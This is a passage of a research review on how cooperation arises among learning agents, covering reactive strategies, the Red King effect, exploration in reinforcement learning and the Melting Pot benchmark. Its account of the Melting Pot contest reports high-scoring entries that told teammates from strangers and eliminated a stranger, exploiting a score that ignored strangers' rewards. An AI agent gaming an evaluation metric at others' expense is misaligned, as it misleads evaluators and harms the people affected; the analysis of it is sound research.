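The first theorem applies to a population in which everyone's forgiveness is at its minimum, and gives a sufficient condition for each outcome:

- If a defector would gain by becoming slightly more reciprocal, then so would everyone else, and the population reaches TFT in a finite number of steps. This half of the theorem assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum.
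- If a certain upper limit on every agent's incentive to reciprocate is negative, the population reaches ALLD in a finite number of steps.

In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, the first condition holds if TFT players make up more than about a third of the population, and the second holds only if they make up less than about one in 125,000. Between those two shares, neither condition holds.

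Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness reached zero. The equal-rate population met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900, after which it was certain to end in ALLD. The mixed population began to forgive again before it met the condition for TFT. It was bound to do so eventually, because forgiving increases a learner's payoff once everyone's responsiveness exceeds c/b. The proof therefore covers only part of the route to cooperation, and the evidence for the rest comes from simulations.

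The second theorem concerns populations in which everyone has the maximum reciprocity. If c/b is below 0.998, the only state in which no agent gains by changing its forgiveness is one where everyone plays GTFT with a responsiveness of c/b. When agents differ in forgiveness, at least one can gain by changing it, because the less forgiving agents have more to gain from responsive partners.

### Recovery after a disturbance

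The second theorem does not imply that a population stays at GTFT. Displacing even one agent can destabilise the population, and raising everyone's forgiveness by a millionth sent an equal-rate population back towards defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested recovery in populations of 250 that started at GTFT. They randomly shifted p and q by at most 0.01 for between 1% and 100% of the agents, and ran 500 simulations with each kind of learning rate. Every agent in the mixed populations returned to maximum reciprocity in every simulation, while no agent in the equal-rate populations ever did.

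They also proved that the population can never recover if all agents have the same learning rate, which must not be too large, and a shock moves them all to the same strategy with a responsiveness below c/b. Each agent then meets only partners that respond too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile, so all the agents become less reciprocal and less forgiving. This never reverses because they always move together. With unequal rates, the agents' strategies diverge at the first step, and the slow learners again keep their reciprocity while the others become less reciprocal.

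The mixed population does very well on the third of the four measures, recovery after disturbance. But it recovers along a slow, indirect path with a series of shrinking swings, so cooperation is resilient but not hard to disturb. The shocks were also small, and the displaced agents kept learning as before.

An unfamiliar partner that never learns would be a harder test. At GTFT, each agent's responsiveness is exactly c/b, so a partner earns about 0.499 per round whatever it does, even if it always defects. Against a permanent defector, the GTFT agent would lose about 0.25 per round. The population could respond by forgiving less, but it would have no punishment in place when the defector arrived.

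### Population size, payoffs and noise

Cooperation became more common as the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c rose. A wider spread of learning rates let populations cooperate at lower ratios, although at some ratios no spread was enough.

In populations of ten, the same settings could lead to cooperation in some runs and defection in others. In populations of 1,000, almost all runs with the same settings ended the same way. The outcome depends on how many highly reciprocal agents survive the collapse, and chance affects that number less in a large population.

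A population with equal learning rates also came close to GTFT when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to every update, much as exploration does. But noise did not help agents that played only one partner. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation.

The earlier paper *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) also found that selfish learners do better in a population than in fixed pairs. Its agents met briefly at random and learned a little from each encounter, and the population could reach the highest possible average payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents with equal learning rates played in a population but still failed, so having many partners is not enough when all agents update at once and nothing makes them diverge.

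### Why this is not a case for constant change

The mixed population nearly settles. It avoids the recurring collapses seen in populations that imitate successful strategies, and it does not need a steady supply of new strategies. It helped that some of the initial variety survived while the agents were learning.

This makes the model weak evidence that keeping a population from settling helps cooperation. In the mutation models, a steady supply of new reciprocators could restore cooperation in a population of defectors, but slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists.

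Slow learners also lose payoff while helping the population. Early in the collapse, an agent that still forgives half of all defections loses about 0.25 per round against a defector, while two defectors playing each other lose nothing. An agent that could raise its own learning rate would escape this loss sooner and still benefit from the later cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin fix each agent's rate for life, so their model does not test whether a useful mix of rates would last if agents could choose their own. They suggest that rates that decline over time would probably help the population settle at GTFT.

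Reactive strategies are also very simple. Agents that remembered their own last move could use extortionate strategies, which claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation, and these might change what happens after forgiveness collapses. Each agent also calculates its best direction against the whole population. Real learners would meet only a sample of the others, and the effect of the resulting errors is unknown.

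### The Red King effect

Once Wolfe and Plotkin's agents reach GTFT, fast and slow learners earn the same. But when two separate populations cooperate with each other, the slower one can gain more. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit each other (a mutualism), the slower-evolving one is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name contrasts with the Red Queen effect, which favours faster evolution.

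In the standard example, a member of one species meets a member of the other, and each is either generous or selfish:

| | Partner generous | Partner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

An individual does better by being selfish if more than two thirds of the other species are generous, and by being generous otherwise. One species ends up entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. Either species can end up in either role, and each does better as the selfish one.

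If both species start with fewer than two thirds generous, generosity spreads in both. The faster species passes two thirds first, which makes selfishness the better strategy for the slower one, so the slower species wins. If both start above two thirds, selfishness spreads in both, and the faster species wins by becoming selfish first. The first case covers 4/9 of all starting points and the second covers 1/9. In the remaining 4/9, speed makes no difference and each species wins half the time. A very large difference in speed therefore raises the share of starting points from which the slower species wins from a half to at most two thirds.

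Bergstrom and Lachmann's chapter *The Red King Effect* (2003) describes slow evolution as tying a species' hands, which lets it commit to a threat. O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017) compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

The effect depends heavily on the game. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, studied groups of 20 in which one generous member is enough to produce the benefit. In that game, selfishness is the better strategy once about 6% of the other species' members are generous. Nearly all starting points lie above that level, so the faster-evolving species usually wins.

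The advantage may also be temporary. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) added chance and rare mutations, which occasionally move the species from one state to the other. With the payoffs in the table, slower evolution was an advantage over 50 generations. In the long run, a species did worse if it evolved slowly because of weaker selection or a smaller population, while differences in generation time or mutation rate hardly mattered.

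A version with a prisoner's dilemma is closer to Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. The symbionts went through 25 generations each time one host was replaced. Frean and Abraham derived the same threshold, with symbionts gaining by cooperating fully if their host's responsiveness exceeds c/b. The hosts evolved into "misers" that gave just enough to stay above it. With b = 4 and c = 1, a miser returns slightly more than a quarter of what it receives and earns about 3.75, while the symbiont earns almost nothing.

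GTFT and the miser have nearly the same responsiveness, but the miser, unlike GTFT, cooperates only some of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The miser succeeds because hosts never play other hosts. In Wolfe and Plotkin's single population, misers would have to play each other.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) similarly found that extortion benefits the slower of two coevolving populations. High average cooperation between two groups can therefore conceal a very unequal division of the gains.

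### Bargaining norms between groups

Human groups can learn at different speeds just because they differ in size. Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* showed that this can put minorities at a disadvantage even without prejudice or any other difference between the groups. If 18 majority and two minority members meet at random, a minority member meets someone from the other group 18 times out of 19, while a majority member does so two times out of 19. Minority members therefore gain experience of the other group nine times as fast.

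O'Connor simulated pairs of agents who divided ten units by each making a demand. If their demands totaled more than ten, neither got anything. Agents remembered their recent encounters with each group and chose the demand that would have done best. In one version, they could demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5. The larger the majority, the more often it ended up demanding 5.5 while the minority demanded 4.5.

The minority's early experience explains this. Asking for 4.5 always succeeds against someone who picks one of these demands at random. Asking for 5 earns 3.3 on average, and asking for 5.5 earns 1.8. Minority members learn this first and start to accept less, and the majority then learns to ask for more.

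If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, asking for 2 is the worst choice against a random partner, and fast learning gives the minority a slight advantage, though most of these simulations ended in an equal split. The advantage became a disadvantage when agents disliked risk, or when an existing discriminatory norm led majority members to start with high demands.

*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports a laboratory test with 112 participants in 14 trials, in which members of minority groups received less.

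Differences in learning speed can also come from what each side has at stake, and they do not always favour the powerful. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how researchers agree on author order. In its model, senior researchers who contribute more have more to lose when a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster than their junior colleagues and can end up accepting a norm that favours the juniors.

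## Reinforcement learners that never stop exploring

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents can calculate which small change of strategy would increase their reward the most. Most reinforcement learning agents have to find out by trial and error. They act, receive a reward, and become more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. An agent that always took the action with the best record could miss when another became better, which keeps happening when its partners are learning too. Designers therefore make agents explore, which keeps their policies (the probabilities with which they choose each action) from becoming fixed.

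Exploration helps cooperation in some experiments and destroys it in others, depending largely on whether the agents could have sustained cooperation in the first place.

### Three ways to keep exploring

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action. After receiving a reward r for an action, it moves that action's estimate a small step towards r + γ·Q_max, where Q_max is its highest current estimate. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now. The discount factor plays the same role as the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

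Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, however low that estimate is.

Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, takes the size of the difference into account. The agent cooperates with probability

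1/[1 + exp((Q_D − Q_C)/τ)]

where τ is the temperature. If defecting looks better by 1, the agent cooperates 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 1 and 48% at 10.

An entropy bonus adds −η·ln(p) to the agent's reward each time it acts, where p is the probability it gave to the action it took. An action it takes 1% of the time earns a bonus of 4.6η, and one it takes 99% of the time earns 0.01η.

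### Chaos in Matching Pennies

*Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) works out how the entropy bonus affects agents that learn together. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which holds its policy, and a critic, which estimates how good each situation is. The analysis assumes that agents gather a lot of experience between updates and that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so chance plays no role.

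With two actions, their equation takes a simple form. Let p be the probability of the first action and z = ln[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds, which are zero when p is 50%. Then

dz/dt = k(A − ηz)

where A is the current advantage of the first action over the second and k is the speed of learning. Without the bonus, z keeps growing for as long as A is positive, and the policy hardens towards certainty. With the bonus, z stops at A/η, which is the softmax rule with η as the temperature. Old advantages also fade from the policy at rate kη instead of piling up.

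In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Geng and colleagues used a version with two states, in which the winning rule flips whenever the first player picks a particular side. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Without the bonus, the players never settled. At γ = 0, their policies followed closed loops. At γ = 0.5, the paths wound around without exactly repeating. At γ = 0.95, the motion was chaotic, and a change of 0.001 in the starting policies eventually led to quite different behaviour. With the bonus, all ten simulated runs reached the same resting point, where each player chose each side half the time in both states. The policies can be described by four log-odds, one for each player in each state, and the bonus by itself shrinks the volume of any set of starting points in these coordinates at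 a rate of 4kη.

Geng and colleagues call this outcome fair cooperation, but that label seems too favorable. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the players gained nothing jointly from calmer play.

Exploration can also keep agents from settling. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent neural-network Q-learners on ordinary Matching Pennies. The agents converged when ε fell to zero by the end of training, but cycled when a small amount of ε-greedy exploration remained. One likely reason is that an ε-greedy agent always favours one side of the coin, unless its value estimates tie exactly, so it cannot settle at the 50% mixture. The entropy bonus, by contrast, pulls an agent towards that mixture.

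### The same bonus in a social dilemma

Geng and colleagues also studied a prisoner's dilemma with a shared environment. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b₁ in the prosperous state or b₂ in the degraded one, with b₁ larger than b₂. Mutual cooperation leads to the prosperous state, and any defection leads to the degraded one.

Here the agents do settle without the bonus, but the outcome depends on where they start. Universal defection is always stable. Cooperating only in the prosperous state is stable if γ is above c/b₁, and cooperating in both states is stable if γ is above c/(b₁ − b₂). With b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.33.

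An agent's own cooperation makes a difference to the next state only if its partner cooperates too. If the partner does so with probability p, cooperating is worth

γp(V₁ − V₂) − c

more than defecting, where V₁ and V₂ are the long-run values of the two states. Among near-certain defectors p is close to zero, so nobody has a reason to change. Exploration raises p for both agents at once. With a moderate bonus, every starting point led to cooperation, at the price of some continued defection. With too large a bonus, the agents simply acted at random.

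The entropy bonus therefore helped by keeping the agents from getting stuck in mutual defection, after which they converged. As in Tkadlec and colleagues' model of frequent mutation, an intermediate bonus worked best.

### Cooperation that lasts two million rounds

*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) removes both the environment and the memory, so the agents cannot respond to anything that happened earlier. Two softmax Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, at a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

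In one run with γ = 0.8, the agents initially cooperated 90% and 70% of the time. They soon appeared to converge on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Then cooperation collapsed, and after another long pause the agents began to oscillate and showed no sign of stopping.

The cooperation lasted because the agents hardly ever tried defecting. While both cooperate, Q_C approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it just took. If Q_D is still 2, for example, an agent defects about once in 440,000 rounds, and each defection raises Q_D by only 0.15.

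Outdated estimates also drive the oscillation. Suppose one agent defects almost all the time, so its estimate of the payoff from cooperating becomes outdated. It still tries cooperating on rare occasions, which eventually corrects the estimate, and it starts to cooperate. Its partner now earns more from both actions, but the partner has been defecting more often than cooperating, so its estimate for defecting rises first. The partner then cooperates much less, and the two agents have swapped roles.

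Earlier mathematical models did not capture this behavior because they updated every estimate at every step. They predicted that the agents would settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps. That resting point also exists in Goll and colleagues' model, but at a temperature of 1 it becomes unstable once γ exceeds about 0.75.

Cooperation would have looked stable in a run stopped after 100,000 steps, or even after a million, because the cooperation rate stays flat until shortly before the collapse. Goll and colleagues recommend watching all the learned values, since a slow drift in one of them may show that the agents have not settled. A more direct test would be to force the agents to defect now and then and see whether Q_D overtakes Q_C.

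Cooperation that lasts two million rounds is arguably good enough for most purposes, and at γ = 0.97 cooperation can outlast any feasible simulation. But an unfamiliar partner could easily exploit these agents. Against a permanent defector, the cooperator's Q_C shrinks by 0.2% per round at γ = 0.8, so it takes about 1,000 rounds to fall from 15 to 2. The defector earns 5 in most of those rounds.

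An ε-greedy version of the same illusion exists. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found that two identical learners in a one-shot donation game can hover where Q_C and Q_D are equal while cooperating most of the time. Whenever defecting looks better, both defect, their payoffs drop, and cooperating soon looks better again. This is possible only if

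ε < 1 − √(c/b)

or about 29% when b is twice c. With more exploration, mutual defection is the only outcome left. Exploration destroys cooperation here, but the cooperation rested on poor estimates to begin with.

### Learners that remember the last round

Cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents remember previous moves. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of ε-greedy learners that respond to both players' last moves. When exploration is rare, only three strategies are stable when both players use them: always defect (ALLD), win-stay lose-shift, and grim trigger, which here cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Tit-for-tat is not stable because the best reply to it is to always cooperate or always defect, depending on the discount factor γ, so a learner has no reason to keep copying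 its partner.

Grim trigger performs poorly under exploration. If ε is 0.01, each agent plays the opposite of its preferred move once in 200 rounds, so two grim-trigger players fall into mutual defection after about 100 rounds on average. They escape only when both cooperate by chance in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds. As a result, they spend only 0.25% of their time in mutual cooperation. Two win-stay lose-shift players usually recover within two rounds and cooperate 98.5% of the time overall.

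Even win-stay lose-shift can stand only so much exploration. For payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula gives the following minimum discount factors:

| Exploration rate ε | Discount factor needed for win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| above 33% | impossible |

Exploration also directly reduces cooperation. At ε = 0.1, two win-stay lose-shift players cooperate only about 86% of the time, because both players defect in the round after each random defection.

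### How much the future has to count

Goll and colleagues' agents have no reason to cooperate, however much weight (γ) they give to future rewards, because their current actions don't change the next round. A higher γ only inflates their estimates and slows the correction of old errors. Among agents that can respond to the past, a higher γ can make cooperation worthwhile.

Geng, Chen and colleagues derived the discount factor at which cooperation becomes stable in several settings. The last column uses a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1:

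| What agents respond to | Stable behaviour | Condition | Minimum γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' last moves | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Both players' last moves | Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Partner's reputation, visible with probability q = 0.9 | Cooperate only with partners in good standing | γ > c/(qb) | 0.22 |
| State of the environment, with a benefit of 5 or 2 | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | 0.33 |

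The condition for grim trigger is the same as the condition for TFT to resist ALLD in the repeated game, except that the discount factor replaces the continuation probability. In the last row, unconditional cooperation is stable, which it never is in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single defection saves c now but lowers the defector's payoff by b₁ − b₂ in the next round, so nobody has to retaliate.

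Large groups weaken this incentive. In a public goods game whose multiplier is 2.8 in the prosperous state and 1.2 in the degraded one, the formula allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four when γ is close to 1, and up to three when γ is 0.7.

Caring about the future makes cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains a possible outcome for agents that remember the last round. The agents still have to escape it, and the simulations made this fairly easy by starting exploration at 100%, lowering it to 1%, and setting γ to 0.999, far above every threshold in the table.

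### When noise helps learners leave defection

Whether learners find cooperation depends largely on chance. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from the learning process, so that every update followed the average experience exactly. From 250 random starting points, at most 40–50% of pairs reached win-stay lose-shift, and reaching that share required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1.

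They then let agents learn from finite batches of a few thousand rounds, so each update contained some sampling error. With otherwise suitable settings, the share of pairs playing win-stay lose-shift rose to more than 80%, and close to 100% for many combinations of parameters. Agents that learned in batches took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, compared with about a million for agents that updated after every round.

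Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that the noise helps because it eventually moves pairs out of the other two equilibria, while pairs that reach win-stay lose-shift by chance tend to stay there.

Geng, Chen and colleagues support this idea with a calculation for Stag Hunt, using payoffs of R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, an ε of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size B. In their approximation, the rate at which agents leave mutual defection falls roughly as exp(−0.6B), while the rate for leaving mutual cooperation falls as exp(−40B). Smaller batches make both moves more likely, but agents still leave cooperation far less often than defection. In simulations that started from defection, agents with smaller batches switched to cooperation sooner.

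The asymmetry comes from the payoffs. According to the calculation, it always holds when R + S is greater than T + P, but if hunting stag were risky enough, the noise could push agents the other way. Unlike exploration, these fluctuations are errors in what the agents learn, and they can help even while the agents' actual moves stay fairly predictable.

### One network for 900 agents

The most direct evidence against exploration comes from Weng and Lee's *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used a single neural network to estimate the value of cooperating and defecting. Engineers often share a network this way because it lets every agent learn from everyone's experience. The network's only inputs were the previous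 moves of the agent and its neighbours.

The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. Agents explored by softmax, at a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature during the first half of that decline. After training, they switched learning off and recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. They repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

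Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased. At D = 0.25, it was relatively high at average temperatures up to about 0.2 and declined markedly above that. More exploration also lowered the largest D at which cooperation stayed above 55%. The decline appeared with up to 2,500 agents and with different network sizes and discount factors, even when agents valued the future more.

Weng and Lee blame the shared network. When one agent explores, it disturbs its neighbours' rewards, and the results go into the data that trains every agent. The same observation can also mean different things at different times, since four cooperating neighbours may be reliable partners or defectors that happen to be exploring. As exploration increased, the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Learning remained stable, but the agents converged on a poor outcome.

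The best support for this diagnosis is an experiment that changed only the network's input. When Weng and Lee added both the current temperature and the progress of training, cooperation no longer declined with more exploration and even rose slightly. Adding only one of the two worked much less well. With the temperature alone, cooperation at high exploration was lower than with neither.

Weng and Lee's test of whether sharing a network matters is weaker. They randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, and found that high exploration harmed cooperation less. But these agents cooperated so little to begin with that Weng and Lee had to lower the threshold for cooperation from 55% to 15%. The result suggests that exploration does less harm when fewer agents share a network, but it doesn't suggest that splitting the network increases cooperation.

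Random choices during the final test could also explain some of the measured decline. At a temperature of 0.10, an agent chooses the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time when the two estimates differ by 0.3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.05. Weng and Lee report that cooperation also fell when agents always chose the action with the higher estimate. However, they give the temperature for that check as 1, which under softmax would make choices more random, so the check is hard to interpret.

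All 900 agents are also copies of one another, so, as with XLand's agents, any cooperation among them is little evidence of how they would treat an unfamiliar partner.

### Exploring actions or whole strategies

Taking random actions is a poor way to discover reciprocity, because the benefit of a strategy such as TFT appears only over several rounds. If an agent prefers to defect and ε is 0.1, it has about a one in ten trillion chance of cooperating ten times in a row. An agent that tried whole strategies could test ten rounds of cooperation in a single experiment, as a mutant does in an evolving population.

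Geng, Chen and colleagues simulated such learners. Each agent chose among 100 reactive strategies, and the reward for a strategy was its long-run average payoff against the current population in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Starting from a uniform mix, the population moved to always defecting (ALLD), then to tit-for-tat (TFT), and then to a generous tit-for-tat that forgave 24% of defections.

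After that it never settled, but kept cycling among GTFT, ALLC and anti-tit-for-tat, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Yet cooperation stayed close to 100%, and the average payoff near the level of mutual cooperation.

The payoffs may explain why the exploiters did so little damage. Anti-tit-for-tat earns about 4.9 per round against ALLC, whose players earn only 4.0 from each other, so it can spread once the population becomes too lenient. But it earns about 2.4 against GTFT, whose players earn 3.8 from each other, and only 2 against itself, so it quickly loses its advantage as it spreads, provided enough GTFT players remain.

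These learners had an easier task than the others in this section because they received the exact long-run payoff of each strategy. An agent that had to estimate those payoffs by playing would need many rounds for each of the 100 strategies, and its partners might have changed before it finished.

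## Deep reinforcement learning with varied and changing co-players

When the other agents in a game change their behaviour, they can push an agent to explore even if it never acts at random, because its old habits earn less reward and it has to find something new. Around 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed using this effect to train agents with deep neural networks. Later experiments tested more directly whether varied co-players lead such agents to cooperate.

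### Social interaction as a curriculum

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that learners who interact keep setting each other new problems, a process they call an autocurriculum. They imagine a solitary player who tries to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. Once the player learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player joins with white stones, the puzzle becomes Go.

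Some of these problems come from competitors, as in Go, and others arise inside a group as social dilemmas. For example, a group may stop its members from overusing a resource by punishing those who take too much, but each member would then rather leave the punishing to someone else. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one dilemma generally creates another, and that this could push groups to develop better and better institutions.

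Leibo and colleagues' paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. Its argument is also compatible with cooperation that keeps collapsing, since in the voluntary public goods game, plain cooperators who leave the punishing to others let defectors return. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an autocurriculum can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but they think humans escape this through their long cultural memory. Training leagues serve a similar purpose by keeping past opponents.

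### Malthusian reinforcement learning

A few months earlier, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) had built a system of this kind in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. It places agents on "islands", separate copies of a game. The agents are divided into one or more species, and all members of a species share a neural network. After each episode, a species becomes more likely to send its members to the islands where they earned the most. Islands where agents do well therefore become more crowded, and a strategy that worked for a few agents may fail for many. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes led to population growth.

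In the game Clamity, each player is a young clam that can swim until it settles permanently, after which it collects food for the rest of the 250-step episode. Settling immediately brings a steady reward, but settling beside a distant patch of nutrients brings more. A lone learner is unlikely to discover this, because every extra step of swimming lowers its reward until it reaches a patch. In a crowd, clams that settle too close together get no food. This pushes them outwards, and eventually some find the patches.

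The experimenters then tested the agents alone. Those trained in groups of changing size swam to a patch, while those trained alone never learned to. Adding a reward for curiosity produced only occasional successes.

In a further comparison, the crowd stayed at 32 agents, about the size that the best islands tended to reach. These agents also found the patches, but apparently less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Crowding alone was therefore enough for agents to discover the patches, and the changing sizes seem to have helped them retain the discovery. It is unclear whether the sizes had to keep changing or whether training in a fixed mix of small and large crowds would have been enough.

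Another game, Allelopathy, has two types of shrub that suppress each other's growth. Agents earn more if they keep eating the same type, and eating it helps the other type grow. Specialists in different shrubs therefore benefit each other. In one version, specialists can earn up to 250 per shrub of one type but only up to 8 per shrub of the other, so each agent would prefer to leave the poorer type to someone else. Populations of four species earned more than populations of one, both per agent and in total, although population sizes shifted in both cases.

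These agents cooperated by dividing labour. None of them had to respond to a partner's defection, so the results are weak evidence about cooperative norms.

### Melting Pot

Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits, so a high score in training may not carry over to new partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem.

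Researchers first train a population of agents in a game world, called a substrate, using any method they like. They then test some of the trained agents in the same world with bots the agents have never encountered. The combination of a world and a set of bots is called a scenario. Training has stopped by the time of the test, although a network with memory can still react to what happens during the episode.

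A designer makes a bot by rewarding it for particular events in the game, and can combine the resulting behaviours with simple rules. In Clean Up, for instance, players earn rewards by harvesting, but the harvest fails unless they take time off to clean a river. One bot cleans only when others are cleaning.

In "resident" scenarios, the trained agents are in the majority, to test whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In "visitor" scenarios, they are in the minority and may have to adopt the local conventions. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor scenario in which four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, so the visitors have to accept green. In other scenarios, every player is a copy of the same trained agent, which reveals behaviour that works only if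 others do something different.

The score is the average reward of the trained agents, excluding the bots, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. Usually the worst agent acts at random and the best is an "exploiter" trained on that scenario.

The original version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. In Stag Hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent matched their selfish counterparts in training but came closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar defectors could exploit them, as happens to a TFT population that has lost the ability to retaliate. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

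*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Most of the standard methods that Agapiou and colleagues tested left a lot of room for improvement, and some of the scores were misleadingly high. None of the methods learned to cooperate in Coins, where players can take coins at each other's expense, but random agents did so badly that every other agent looked good. If the worst agent earned −100 and the best earned 10, an agent that earned nothing would score 0.91.

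### What the contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the substrates, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the final round, the organisers tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier methods.

The winning entry used rules its developers had written separately for each game, with no learning. The rules included a way to tell the team's own agents from strangers. High-scoring teams, especially those with hand-written rules, often left the strangers with low rewards. In one episode of a game about claiming territory, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the land. The scoring rule allowed this because it did not count the strangers' rewards.

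The final scenarios were also less new to the teams than intended. The 22 practice scenarios resembled them more than the organisers had expected, and teams received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios while they could still change their entries.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest results, estimating each entry's prosocial abilities from its performance in scenarios with different demands. The top entries were more likely to score highly where those abilities were not needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. The contest therefore shows that agents can do well for themselves among strangers, but a high score is poor evidence that an agent cooperates with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies this kind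 of testing to agents based on language models.

### Does a larger population help?

The contest entries differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores whether varied training partners help. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) changed only the number of agents that trained together. They used populations of one, two, four and eight agents, and also 16 in one game. In a population of one, every player is the same agent. Each population trained on a single level, and they used the same set of levels for every population size.

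They measured diversity as the probability that two agents from a population choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games, but that improved performance in only two of them:

| Game | Players | Task | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 6 | Pick apples, which grow back only if others remain nearby | None detected |
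| Traffic Navigation | 8 | Reach a goal without colliding | None detected |
| Overcooked | 2 | Cook soup together for a shared reward | Higher rewards |
| Capture the Flag | 4 | Beat the opposing team | Stronger teams |

In Capture the Flag, ratings rose from 751 for a population of one agent to 936 for two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for 16. On the Elo scale used in chess, a team from a population of two should beat one from a population of one about 74% of the time. A team from a population of 16 should beat one from a population of eight only 53% of the time.

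HarvestPatch is the only social dilemma of the four. Diversity may have failed to help there because the agents, although they started from different random networks and learned separately, all used the same algorithm to maximise their own reward. Eight such agents may take different routes to the apples without any of them being a reciprocator. An archive of past opponents has the same limitation in the donation game.

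The test might also have missed an improvement in cooperation. McKee and colleagues placed one agent in a group of five from another population and recorded only that agent's reward. An agent that had learned restraint would leave more apples for the others, but its own reward might not rise.

A separate experiment that varied the number of training levels suggests this is a real concern. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one level and then joined a group trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents that had trained on many levels and joined a group trained on few. This may be because varied levels made agents more restrained, which benefited their companions more than themselves.

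McKee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which populations did better in social dilemmas such as HarvestPatch when their members had different built-in preferences about how to share rewards. But those preferences also changed the agents' goals, so the benefit may not come from variety alone.

### Shaping what a partner learns

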